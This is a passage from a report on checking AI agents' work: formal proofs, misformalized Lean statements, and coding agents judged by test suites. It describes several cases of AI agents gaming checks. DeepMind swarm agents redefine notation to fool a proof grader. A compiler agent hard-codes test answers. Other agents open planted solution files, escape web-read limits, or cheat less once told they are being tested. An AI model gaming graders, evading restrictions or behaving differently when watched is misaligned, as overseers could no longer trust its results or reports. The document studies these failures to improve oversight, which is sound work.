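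Even with a goal this checkable, Anthropic kept tight limits on the agents. Each one worked in its own sandbox with no internet access, and could reach the Claude model, the repository and the database only through a gateway. An automatic classifier screened each command and edit in advance, and a separate monitor later reviewed everything the team had done. Martin says this was because no single layer of defence is enough to contain a team of agents.

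The agents needed these limits even though their goal was checkable, because a valid proof is evidence only about the theorem. An agent that stole a password or attacked another computer while looking for a shortcut could still submit a flawless proof. The agents could also run commands, which gave them far more power than writing mathematics requires. Internet access would have added to the danger. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes OpenAI agents that were supposed only to read the web but found a way to post on a German wiki, where they shared answers and ways around their restrictions. Other agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

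Agents can cause harm without behaving badly. When Anthropic ran teams of 100 agents on a shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. A proof checker would not have detected this side effect. Using separate machines solved the problem.

The safety of large teams is also harder to establish. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that a group of agents may lack safety properties that each member has, and may have dangerous capabilities that no member has alone. Tests on a single agent are therefore weak evidence about how 1,000 of them will behave together.

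The sandboxes hardly limited the agents, because Lean and Mathlib were already inside and they could write and check proofs without outside access. Agents can't do many other jobs with a checkable result, such as booking a flight, inside such a sandbox.

### DeepMind's agents and a weak grader

Google DeepMind's experiment had a similar goal but a much weaker program for accepting proofs. Paglieri and five colleagues describe it in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026). They gave 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro 71 problems from Formal Conjectures, a collection of mathematical statements in Lean that ranges from simple exercises to unsolved problems. According to Clark, the agents could post on a bulletin board, send each other private messages and read a shared library, which automatically published every solution the grader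 accepted.

The agents were told that their proofs had to be genuine and that any attempt to bypass verification would earn zero credit. Only the grader enforced this ban, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

According to the technology site tbreak, the grader searched the file for forbidden words, confirmed that the protected part of the text matched the original character for character, and checked that the file compiled. It did not check whether the statement still meant the same thing.

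In just under an hour, the agents honestly solved 37 problems. Then an agent called prover-theta found that the grader misread answers containing nested brackets, and got around this by defining a name elsewhere in the file. It then noticed a much larger gap. The list of forbidden words covered only four Lean commands and left out the one for defining local notation.

Suppose the protected text states that every perfect number is even. An agent adds a line above it that redefines "is even" to mean something true of every number. The protected text still matches, the file contains no forbidden word, and it compiles because the altered statement is trivial to prove. The kernel has checked the proof correctly, but the grader credits the agent with solving a hard problem.

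The library then published the fake solutions alongside the real ones. Agents looking for proof techniques worked out the trick and copied it, and within 27 minutes the swarm had "solved" the other 34 problems. The share of accepted work that was wrong had risen from zero to 48%. In the formula for that share, one agent's discovery had raised *a*, the rate at which wrong work passes, for every agent that read the library. The agents had probably solved the easier problems by then, so *q*, the chance of an honest success, was already low when *a* rose.

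The agents all ran on the same model, but they reacted differently. Nine of the 100 ignored the ban and used the exploit. Five more hesitated, then joined in. One of the five had seen fake proofs go unpunished and concluded that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". Another 24 refused to cheat and tried to stop the others. One of them tested the flaw privately, declined to use it, posted a public warning and filed a bug report. Others declared a boycott, asked the organisers to take credit away from the cheats, or proposed repairs to the grader.

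The agents' complaints went to a feedback channel that nobody read until the run was over, and the agents had no way to dispute a solution or remove it from the library. Of the 38 agents that knew about the exploit, 14 cheated, or 37%. The other 62 never noticed it, so their honesty shows little about what they would have done if they had. The same split between cheats, converts and whistleblowers appeared in other runs.

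### What the agents stood to gain

| | Anthropic's Fermat runs | DeepMind's swarm |
|---|---|---|
| What people fixed in advance | The meaning of the final theorem; in the rerun, also 59 milestones and their definitions | The text of 71 problems, but not the meaning of their symbols |
| How a result gained acceptance | In the first run, a full rebuild, a check of the axioms, Comparator and a second kernel | A list of forbidden words, a text match and compilation |
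| What a fake proof would earn | A temporary mark on a shared project | Sole credit for the problem |
| Whether an honest solution existed | Yes, since 1995 | Not known for the unsolved problems |

DeepMind's rules locked each problem to whichever agent submitted first. An honest agent could spend half an hour on a proof and lose the problem to a fake that took seconds, so honest work was more likely to be wasted as cheating spread. Anthropic's agents were all working towards one theorem, so an agent would have gained little by faking a proof of an intermediate lemma, and in the first run the fake would probably have broken the final build.

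The two teams also used different models and worked on different problems, so the comparison can't show how much of the cheating came from the incentives. The grader never checked whether what an agent had proved meant the same thing as the original problem, which is enough to explain how the fakes passed.

### Would a better grader have been enough?

Paglieri and colleagues expect agents to keep finding ways around repairs to graders, with the advantage of speed and persistence, The Next Web reports. They compare the shared library to a common resource such as a fishery, and draw on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage such resources. They recommend graduated penalties, ways to settle disputes, and a say for the agents in making the rules. They think the agents were capable of upholding norms but lacked the institutions to do so.

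Their view looks too pessimistic for this exploit. Comparator was already public in November 2025, when Morrison, Rute and Böving (2025) discussed it on Lean's online forum, nine months before the paper appeared. It would have blocked the redefined statements and all other tricks of this kind, because it compares meanings and doesn't need a list of the ways an agent might change them. Some of DeepMind's agents proposed much the same fix, which was to verify that each proof matched the original statement.

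Comparator also has limits. Böving said at the time that public users had not yet tested it under pressure, and Rute noted that tools of this kind sometimes reject good work over tiny differences in syntax. A more serious problem arises when a task asks for an answer as well as a proof. Suppose an agent has to say whether a conjecture is true or false, and then prove that the conjecture is equivalent to that answer. The agent can give the conjecture itself as the answer, then prove that it is equivalent to itself, which is valid but doesn't show whether the conjecture is true. Comparator's documentation says that such tasks always need an additional check, possibly by a person. At least some of DeepMind's problems were probably of this kind, since its grader had code for extracting answers.

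So a better grader would have been enough for problems with a fixed statement, apart from any undiscovered bugs in the kernel or the sandbox. The argument for institutions is more persuasive for work where nobody can write down the intended meaning so exactly. Even there, the institutions would need some way to decide which agent is right. If one agent calls a solution fake and another defends it, a person or a better checker still has to examine it. DeepMind could also have taken the simpler step of having someone read the complaints as they arrived.

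### How one accepted cheat leads to others

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test more directly how cheating spreads and what stops it. The agents wrote code for programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent that passed every test had almost certainly cheated.

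Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' code, labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer examined the code, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw one of those cheats still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat both as permission and as a demonstration of how to cheat.

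Even a single sentence about the rules could lead agents to cheat. When agents working alone were told that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, though they had not seen any other agent do so. Among agents that had an empty team record and were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated. An accurate description of an automatic check may therefore encourage some agents to treat passing it as the goal.

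The effect varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The tasks could not be passed honestly, which probably makes cheating more tempting than in ordinary work. In that respect they resemble DeepMind's unsolved problems, although a much smaller share of the DeepMind agents that knew of the exploit used it.

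Cheating also spread between neighbours in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six others. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When agents got a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not. The gap narrowed to 39% versus 32% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Starting a new agent for each task may therefore remove much of the effect.

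Vaid tried simple versions of two of DeepMind's proposed remedies. One was to reverse a decision. Adding a line saying that an audit had overturned the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%. The other was to let honest agents object. A chat message that named the faulty test and the rule against cheating worked well if the system had not yet labelled the cheat, with 20% of agents cheating, but 82% cheated if the system had already accepted it.

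Penalties and warnings can therefore help, but much less once the system has accepted a cheat. Vaid recommends labelling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then. DeepMind's whistleblowers could not warn others that early, because the library published each fake as soon as the grader accepted it.

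## Correct proofs of the wrong statement

DeepMind's agents changed the meaning of statements that people had written correctly. A formal statement can also be wrong from the start, and then even an honest agent with a flawless checker will produce a valid proof of something other than what people intended. Researchers call this a *misformalization*. It is easiest to see in mathematics, where Lean's kernel rules out most other errors. Software adds a difficulty, because a proof about a program also relies on assumptions about the machine that runs it.

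### Five ways to mistranslate a statement

Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, list five patterns of mistranslation that earlier studies had reported.

| Pattern | What the person meant | What the Lean statement means |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong definition | The curve has a slope at every point | The curve has no breaks |
| Missing or extra assumption | 997 different points have at least 1,991 midpoints between them | The same, for 997 points that may all coincide |
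| Substituted goal | Find the value of f(4, 1981) | Prove a rule that leads from each value f(4, y) to the next |
| Quantifier error | For every whole number there is a larger one | One whole number is larger than all the others |
| Changed default meaning | 3/2 = 1.5 | 3/2 = 1, because Lean takes the numbers to be whole and rounds down |

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found the errors about midpoints and f(4, 1981) in published collections of problems that researchers use to compare AI provers.

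A changed default is especially easy to miss, because Lean gives a value to expressions that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined. Dividing by zero gives 0, and so does taking the square root of −1. In the natural numbers, 5 − 7 is 0. A mathematician who doesn't know these conventions can miss the error in a faulty statement.

Some of these errors do much more harm than others. If the 997 points all coincide, they have only one midpoint, so the mistranslated statement is false. No agent can prove it, and the only harm is wasted effort. An error that makes the statement weaker than the person intended is worse, because an agent can then prove the weaker statement easily and the checker will accept the proof.

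### A true statement about nothing

An early version of CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, contained a statement that looked right but was trivially true. The problem concerns endless words made of the letters a and b that repeat at regular intervals, such as …aabaabaab…, which repeats every 3 letters. It asks for a proof that if the shortest interval N is greater than 2ⁿ, then at least n shorter words appear inside the long one in a particular way. The Lean version placed three conditions on the long word W:

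1. N is greater than 2ⁿ.
2. Shifting W by N letters leaves it unchanged.
3. For every N′ smaller than N, shifting W by N′ letters changes it.

The last condition can't be satisfied, though it seems a natural way of saying that N is the shortest interval. Since N is greater than 0, the condition applies to N′ = 0, where it would hold only if shifting a word by 0 letters changed the word.

No word therefore meets all three conditions, so any claim about all words that do is automatically true, just as any claim about all married bachelors is. An agent could prove the theorem in a few lines by pointing out the contradiction, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof, even though the agent would have done none of the intended mathematics. Requiring N′ to be greater than 0 fixes the statement, and the benchmark's makers have since corrected it.

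### How common these errors are

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 findings. In 398 cases, they also produced a machine-verifiable certificate of an error, such as a counterexample or a set of contradictory conditions.

Neither the 4,833 findings nor the 398 certified findings can be read as an error rate. Many of the 4,833 are only warnings, including 1,518 about a possible division by zero, and a problem that appears in several versions is counted several times. Half of the 398 certified findings come from one benchmark, ProverBench, whose files contained axioms that a solver could cite instead of proving the problem. The largest benchmark, FormalMath, had 141 certified findings in 5,560 problems, or about 2.5 per 100. Its true rate of bad statements is probably higher,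 because the automatic checks miss statements that make sense but differ from the original problem.

These defects make some scores too low and others too high. Ammanamanchi and colleagues hand-corrected 20 statements with certified defects. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, which were unprovable, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. In another benchmark, ProofNet, many statements were weaker than the textbook exercises they were based on, and the provers' scores fell after people repaired the statements.

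A surprisingly easy proof can be a sign that the statement proved is weaker than intended. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, appeared to solve number 124 on its own. The problem's statement in Lean was weaker than the question Erdős had in mind, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

An agent's repeated failure to prove a statement can also be a warning that the statement is false. *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) describes about 500 hours of supervised work with Claude Opus 4.5, which produced some 30,000 lines of Lean on the theory of how well models learn from data. Three false statements survived several rounds of the AI's own review. One used a rectangle as an upper limit on the area under a curve, which fails if the curve rises above the rectangle. For each of the three, the agent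 kept failing to complete the proof and proposed increasingly drastic rewrites until a person constructed a counterexample.

Zhang and colleagues consider a successful proof of a misformalized goal the most dangerous failure they encountered. Their three examples were less dangerous because the statements were false and Lean never accepted a proof of them. But the agent's review had passed all three, so it might also have passed a statement that was true but too weak, and no later check would have stopped the proof. They recommend that a person review every statement before an agent tries to prove it.

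### When Lean proves the theorem but not the paper

In 2026, OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. It published a paper in ordinary mathematical language and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, accept that the Lean proof establishes the theorem, but argue that it does not show the paper's proof is correct, because the two proofs differ.

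To illustrate the problem, they gave ChatGPT a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

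Bastounis and colleagues found less elementary mismatches in the Navier-Stokes work. One lemma in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean result needs m + 5, so it proves less than the paper claims. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument. They say people should review the paper like any other, but do not say that it is wrong.

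They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a problem that no program can solve. So no translator can be right about every possible text. Translating an ordinary paper may still be possible, and a person can still compare one theorem with its Lean version.

A proof that Lean accepts is therefore enough if the person only wanted to know whether the theorem is true, because the specification is then a single statement. If they wanted to know whether the paper is correct, the specification would have to include every lemma in it, and a different proof of the final theorem would not count as success.

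### What a proof about a program assumes

To verify a program formally, its developers write a specification of how it should behave and prove that the program always meets it. A proof can cover every input, whereas tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried. But developers must still assume that they have described the operating system, network and hardware accurately, and that their compiler and proof checker work. The *trusted computing base* is everything that a proof relies on but does not establish.

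*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in which several servers keep copies of the same data. All three had machine-checked proofs, but the study found 16 bugs.

| Where the bug lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require a server to carry out each request exactly once |
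| The verification tools | 3 | An interruption at the wrong moment could make the tools pass an incorrect program |
| The code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi assumed that a client's request would arrive all at once, and the server crashed when only part of it arrived |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

The researchers searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate. Protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and the team found many protocol bugs in mature systems without proofs. In the three verified prototypes, they found bugs only in the surrounding specifications, tools and connecting code, typically a few hundred lines, so the proofs had worked where they applied. A testing toolkit that the team aimed at these parts detected 13 of the 16 bugs. The sample is small, but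 it suggests that testing remains useful after a proof, particularly for the assumptions behind it.

In a similar, more recent case, Succinct Labs announced a project in October 2025 to verify in Lean all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, its system for producing cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. In a review published by the Ethereum Foundation, Gunton finds that the work established strong security properties for certain parts of the system, and also describes known limitations and further gaps discovered only later.

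### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

Verifying software used to take years of expert effort, so it was impractical for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. The proofs are written in Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, and total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), so nobody will read them.

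The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each library has small test programs that pass these inputs to its functions. According to OpenNET's Russian-language news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the team automatically converted these test programs into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input would make the test programs fail.

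EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the limits of the guarantee. Put together, one such proof establishes the following:

> For every input smaller than 64 MB, this compiled test program, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

This is a much stronger result than fuzzing can give, because it covers every input below the size limit. Attackers often exploit memory errors, so it also rules out an important class of attacks. OpenNET reports that in trying to find proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow, a kind of memory error, in the widely used library libexpat.

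But the guarantee doesn't cover functions that the test program never calls, larger inputs, or versions of the library compiled for other kinds of processor. It also holds only if the models of the processor and Linux are accurate, much as Verdi's proof relied on assumptions about how requests would arrive.

A proof that a library doesn't crash under stated conditions generally doesn't show that it gives correct answers. A library for unpacking compressed files could pass while returning the wrong contents every time, or while rejecting every input. This matters because Claude sometimes patched a library before proving anything about it, so the library's own tests or its maintainers have to confirm that the patched code still does its job.

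A proof can show that a program's answers are correct if somebody specifies what the correct answers are. For example, if a test program asserts that unpacking a packed file returns the original, the proof covers that assertion. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to its published standard. Most software has no such standard. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs as violations of the implicit rules for how software should work. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, so a program that never crashes can still contain many of them.

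The project did avoid one common weakness by proving properties of the compiled code itself rather than of a description of it. In September 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, reported that he had asked Claude to formalize another piece of Anthropic's software in Lean and had got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcome the result but point out that it does not show the software is correct. A proof about a Lean description of a program applies to the real program only if the description is accurate.

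The phrase "formally verified" can refer to any of these results. Keles (2026) has argued for two years that verifiability limits how much leverage people can get from AI, a view close to the principle this report examines. Yet he writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that hearing that a system is formally verified does not make him confident that it is correct.

### Ways to check a specification

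The most general remedy is for a person to read the specification. A reviewer who knows both the subject and the conventions of the formal language can catch all five patterns of mistranslation, and can skip the proof because the kernel has checked it. But the reviewer also has to read the definitions that the statement uses, and the definitions those rely on.

Yanahama and Sannai wrote a program, Lean Compass, that produces this reading list. It starts from the theorem and follows every definition that could affect what the theorem means. It leaves out anything that appears only in a proof, and it assumes that Lean's standard library and Mathlib are correct. For one theorem about Brownian motion, the random movement of small particles, it cut the list from 227 items to 14.

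Searching for counterexamples takes less work, because a program can do much of it by trying small or extreme values. Such a search would quickly refute the false statement about midpoints by placing all 997 points in the same spot. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found 79 counterexamples this way. But the search can't catch a statement that is true but different from the intended one, such as 3/2 = 1, which is true of whole numbers in Lean.

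Empty statements need a different test. Before proving a theorem about all words that meet certain conditions, an agent can be required to produce one such word. In the CombiBench example, …aabaabaab… should qualify with N = 3 and n = 1, but any attempt to prove that it does would fail at N′ = 0 and expose the mistake. Fonseca and colleagues recommend similar checks for software, such as proving that a specification has the properties its writers expect, or using the specification to verify an application that depends on it. For instance, nobody could prove from IronFleet's specification that a payment application built on it charges each customer only once. Such checks cover only the properties that somebody thinks to check.

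Two people or agents can also formalize the same sentence independently and then try to prove that their versions are equivalent. This catches a slip that only one of them made, such as a forgotten assumption, but not a misunderstanding they share, which is more likely if both are copies of the same model. If they can't prove equivalence, both versions may still be correct, since definitions that mathematicians treat as interchangeable can be hard to prove equivalent in Lean.

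An existing program or text can sometimes supply the specification. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a system that takes code in Rocq and generates a theorem that any correct translation into Lean must satisfy. AI models working on their own produced verified translations of 97% of the 1,276 statements in a textbook. Nobody had to write a specification for each statement, but a mistake in the original would carry over into the translation.

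Language models can also help with reviewing, mainly by pointing people to suspicious statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a set of 92 problems, many with known errors, and asked it to check each for six types of error. It detected 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, use a model's judgement to decide how far to trust a Lean proof as evidence about an argument in ordinary language. The model scores from 0 to 1 how well the Lean statement preserves the original's assumptions (P), its conclusion (C) and its overall meaning (H). The combined score is

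S = √(P × C) × H,

so a statement that loses the conclusion entirely scores zero however well it keeps the assumptions. On 350 olympiad problems, the system correctly identified the first error in a proof, or the absence of any, 81.4% of the time. The same model judging the proofs directly managed 72.3%. The system also splits proofs into smaller steps, so the score alone may not account for the improvement.

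### Can people keep reading the specifications?

So far, reading the statement has usually been feasible in mathematics. In three projects made up mostly of proofs, Lean Compass shortened the reading list by 94 to 99% on average. For one version of the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out, the list fell from 309 items to the theorem alone. In a cryptography project made up largely of definitions, the average reduction was only 27%, because changing almost any definition could change what the theorems meant.

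The number of items left matters more to a reviewer than the percentage removed. Four of the cryptography project's five theorems left between 8 and 22 items to read, while some theorems in a much larger project on Fourier series left 105 after a reduction of about 90%. An expert could still read either list, although Yanahama and Sannai did not measure how long a review takes.

Software is likely to be harder. The 239 test programs are manageable because they share one property, so a single careful review of what "does not crash" means covers them all. But a property that applies to every library captures little of what any particular library is for. Showing that a payroll system pays people correctly would require a specification of tax rules, pensions, overtime and sick leave, and that specification could be nearly as complicated as the program.

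Tolmach and Klaus think the bottleneck has already moved from writing proofs to writing specifications and choosing the right assumptions. Agents can also draft specifications, but the false statements in Zhang and colleagues' project passed the agent's own review. As proofs become easier to produce, people can leave agents alone with more of the proving, but only as fast as someone other than the agent can check the statements being proved.

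## Coding agents judged by test suites

Very little software has a formal specification. Developers mostly rely on test suites, which are collections of short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected answers. Running a suite usually takes seconds or minutes, so a coding agent can write code, run the suite and revise its work until every test passes, without a person taking part.

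### What a test suite leaves open

A year has a 29 February if it is divisible by 4, except that years ending in 00 must be divisible by 400. Suppose a developer asks an agent for a function that applies this rule and supplies three tests. The answer should be no for 2023, and yes for 2024 and 2000. This function passes all three:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0    # no remainder after dividing by 4
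```

A leap-year function that checks only whether a year is divisible by 4 is wrong about 1900 and 2100, but it can pass a test suite that covers just three other years. Those tests check only a sample of the behaviour the developer wants. Passing them is good evidence that the function is correct only if the wrong functions an agent is likely to write would fail.

Here is another function that passes:

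```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year in (2000, 2024)
```

The first function contains an honest mistake about the calendar, while the second returns expected answers that its author looked up. Both pass the suite, but they need different remedies. A test for 1900 would catch only the first function. A test for 2028 would catch only the second, though an agent that can read the new test can also add 2028 to its list.

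### Honest work that passes weak tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build 30 programs, ranging from a small parser to an operating system kernel, from written specifications. The agents worked for hours without human involvement and could run a visible set of tests, most of which covered one feature at a time. A hidden set then tested the same features in combination, without adding any requirements.

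One of the programs was a database. Agents often wrote separate pieces of code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, and each piece worked on its own. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code could not find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues do not consider this deliberate cheating. The agent had improved what the visible tests measured, which did not include whether the pieces worked together.

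Much larger suites can have similar gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. The compiler passed a standard suite of more than 900 C programs, and on SpecBench's hidden tests it handled over 97% of the valid programs that combined several features. But it also accepted many invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The standard suite missed this because it checks only that correct programs give correct results.

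Test suites also commonly miss security flaws. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports that the agent's code passed functional tests on 64.8% of tasks and security tests on 36.9%. *Claude Fable 5* (Compagna, 2026) describes the company's earlier trial on 200 tasks, in which an older model scored 59.8% on functional tests and 19.0% on security tests. Endor Labs sells security tools, so it has an interest in the result, but a difference this large suggests that ordinary tests are a poor guide to whether code is safe to deploy.

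Maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, or "merges", also want code that they can read and maintain. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives agents 500 real problems to fix from open-source Python projects and scores each fix with tests that the agent can't see. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 AI-written fixes for its study *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Of these fixes, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

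The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for how strict they were. METR also showed them human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of these. It then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests.

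Some of the rejected fixes had only stylistic faults, while others broke code elsewhere or failed to solve the problem. Whether a badly written fix counts as a false accept depends on what the person wanted. It may satisfy a user who just needs the bug gone, but a maintainer will have to work with that code for years. METR's figure of one half may be out of date, since the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents had a single attempt with no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise after a review.

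Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). Most of the flawed problems had tests that required something the task description did not mention. In one case the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, and the 82 flawed ones are about 16% of the whole benchmark.

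OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Again, most of the faults would not let bad work through. AI agents working with a researcher found tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix in 4.1% of tasks, and human engineers found such tests in 9.4%. Both groups looked only at the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they may have missed weak tests in the rest.

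FrontierCode is an attempt at a better check. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes grading that combines hidden tests with a maintainer's written criteria for correctness, style and the project's conventions. At launch the best model scored 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks. The tasks are also difficult, so the low score can't be attributed to the stricter grading alone.

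### Work aimed at the tests

SpecBench also produced an extreme case of deliberate cheating. One agent, asked to write a C compiler, instead ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its submission recognised each test program and returned the stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the run kept whichever version scored highest on the visible tests, which was the table. Automatic selection can therefore favour cheating even if an agent cheats only once in many attempts.

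Zhao and colleagues call any gap between visible and hidden scores reward hacking, so their term covers more than deliberate cheating. They examined the programs by hand and found few deliberate exploits. Most gaps came from features that did not work together or from missed edge cases. Large gaps became more common as programs grew. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Nearly every model scored close to full marks on the visible tests, so those scores did not distinguish working systems from broken ones.

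*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) planted a shortcut in each of 89 tasks to count directly how often agents deliberately took one. The tasks come from Terminal Bench, in which agents work by typing commands, for example to recover a database or train a text classifier. The researchers put the reference solution and the grading tests in a folder called `admin` that the agent could open, and installed software that recorded every access, so nobody had to judge from a transcript whether the agent had looked. They ran five agents on every task under five sets of instructions, for a total of 2,225 runs. The table gives the share of completed runs in which the agent opened the planted files.

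| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told there may be an information leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read `admin` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

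Roth and colleagues consider the second column of results the most realistic, because a developer can tell an agent not to cheat but rarely knows which loophole it will find. The general warning not to cheat roughly halved the rate for four of the models, while Gemini's rose. Agents also opened the files more often on harder tasks, where a checker's mistakes matter most.

The rates without a warning probably overstate dishonesty. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but did not explicitly forbid opening them. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. But the software missed any cheating that did not involve the folder. Even a precise ban could be open to interpretation. GLM-5.2 had been told not to read the contents of `admin`. After running the solution script, it reasoned that running a file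 might not count as reading it.

An older benchmark, ImpossibleBench (2025), measures a different kind of cheating. Its tests contradict the written task, so an agent can pass only by ignoring what the person asked for. Vaid's experiments on how cheating spreads used the same idea. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on ImpossibleBench, and the models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another 2025 benchmark, the same four cheated at most 2% of the time. GLM-5.2 cheated more than the other three on the planted folders but less than any of them on ImpossibleBench. A model's cheating rate therefore depends heavily on which shortcut is available, and a low rate on one benchmark is weak evidence that the rate will be low on another.

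### When a model can recognise a test

Some of the newest models rarely cheat when tested for it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when the safety company Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But a low rate is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside the test.

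*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) gives a reason to doubt low cheating rates in tests. On a benchmark of honeypots, tasks with a planted opportunity to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. peralice then chose a honeypot on which Fable 5.2 still cheated and added one line to the start of the instructions: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

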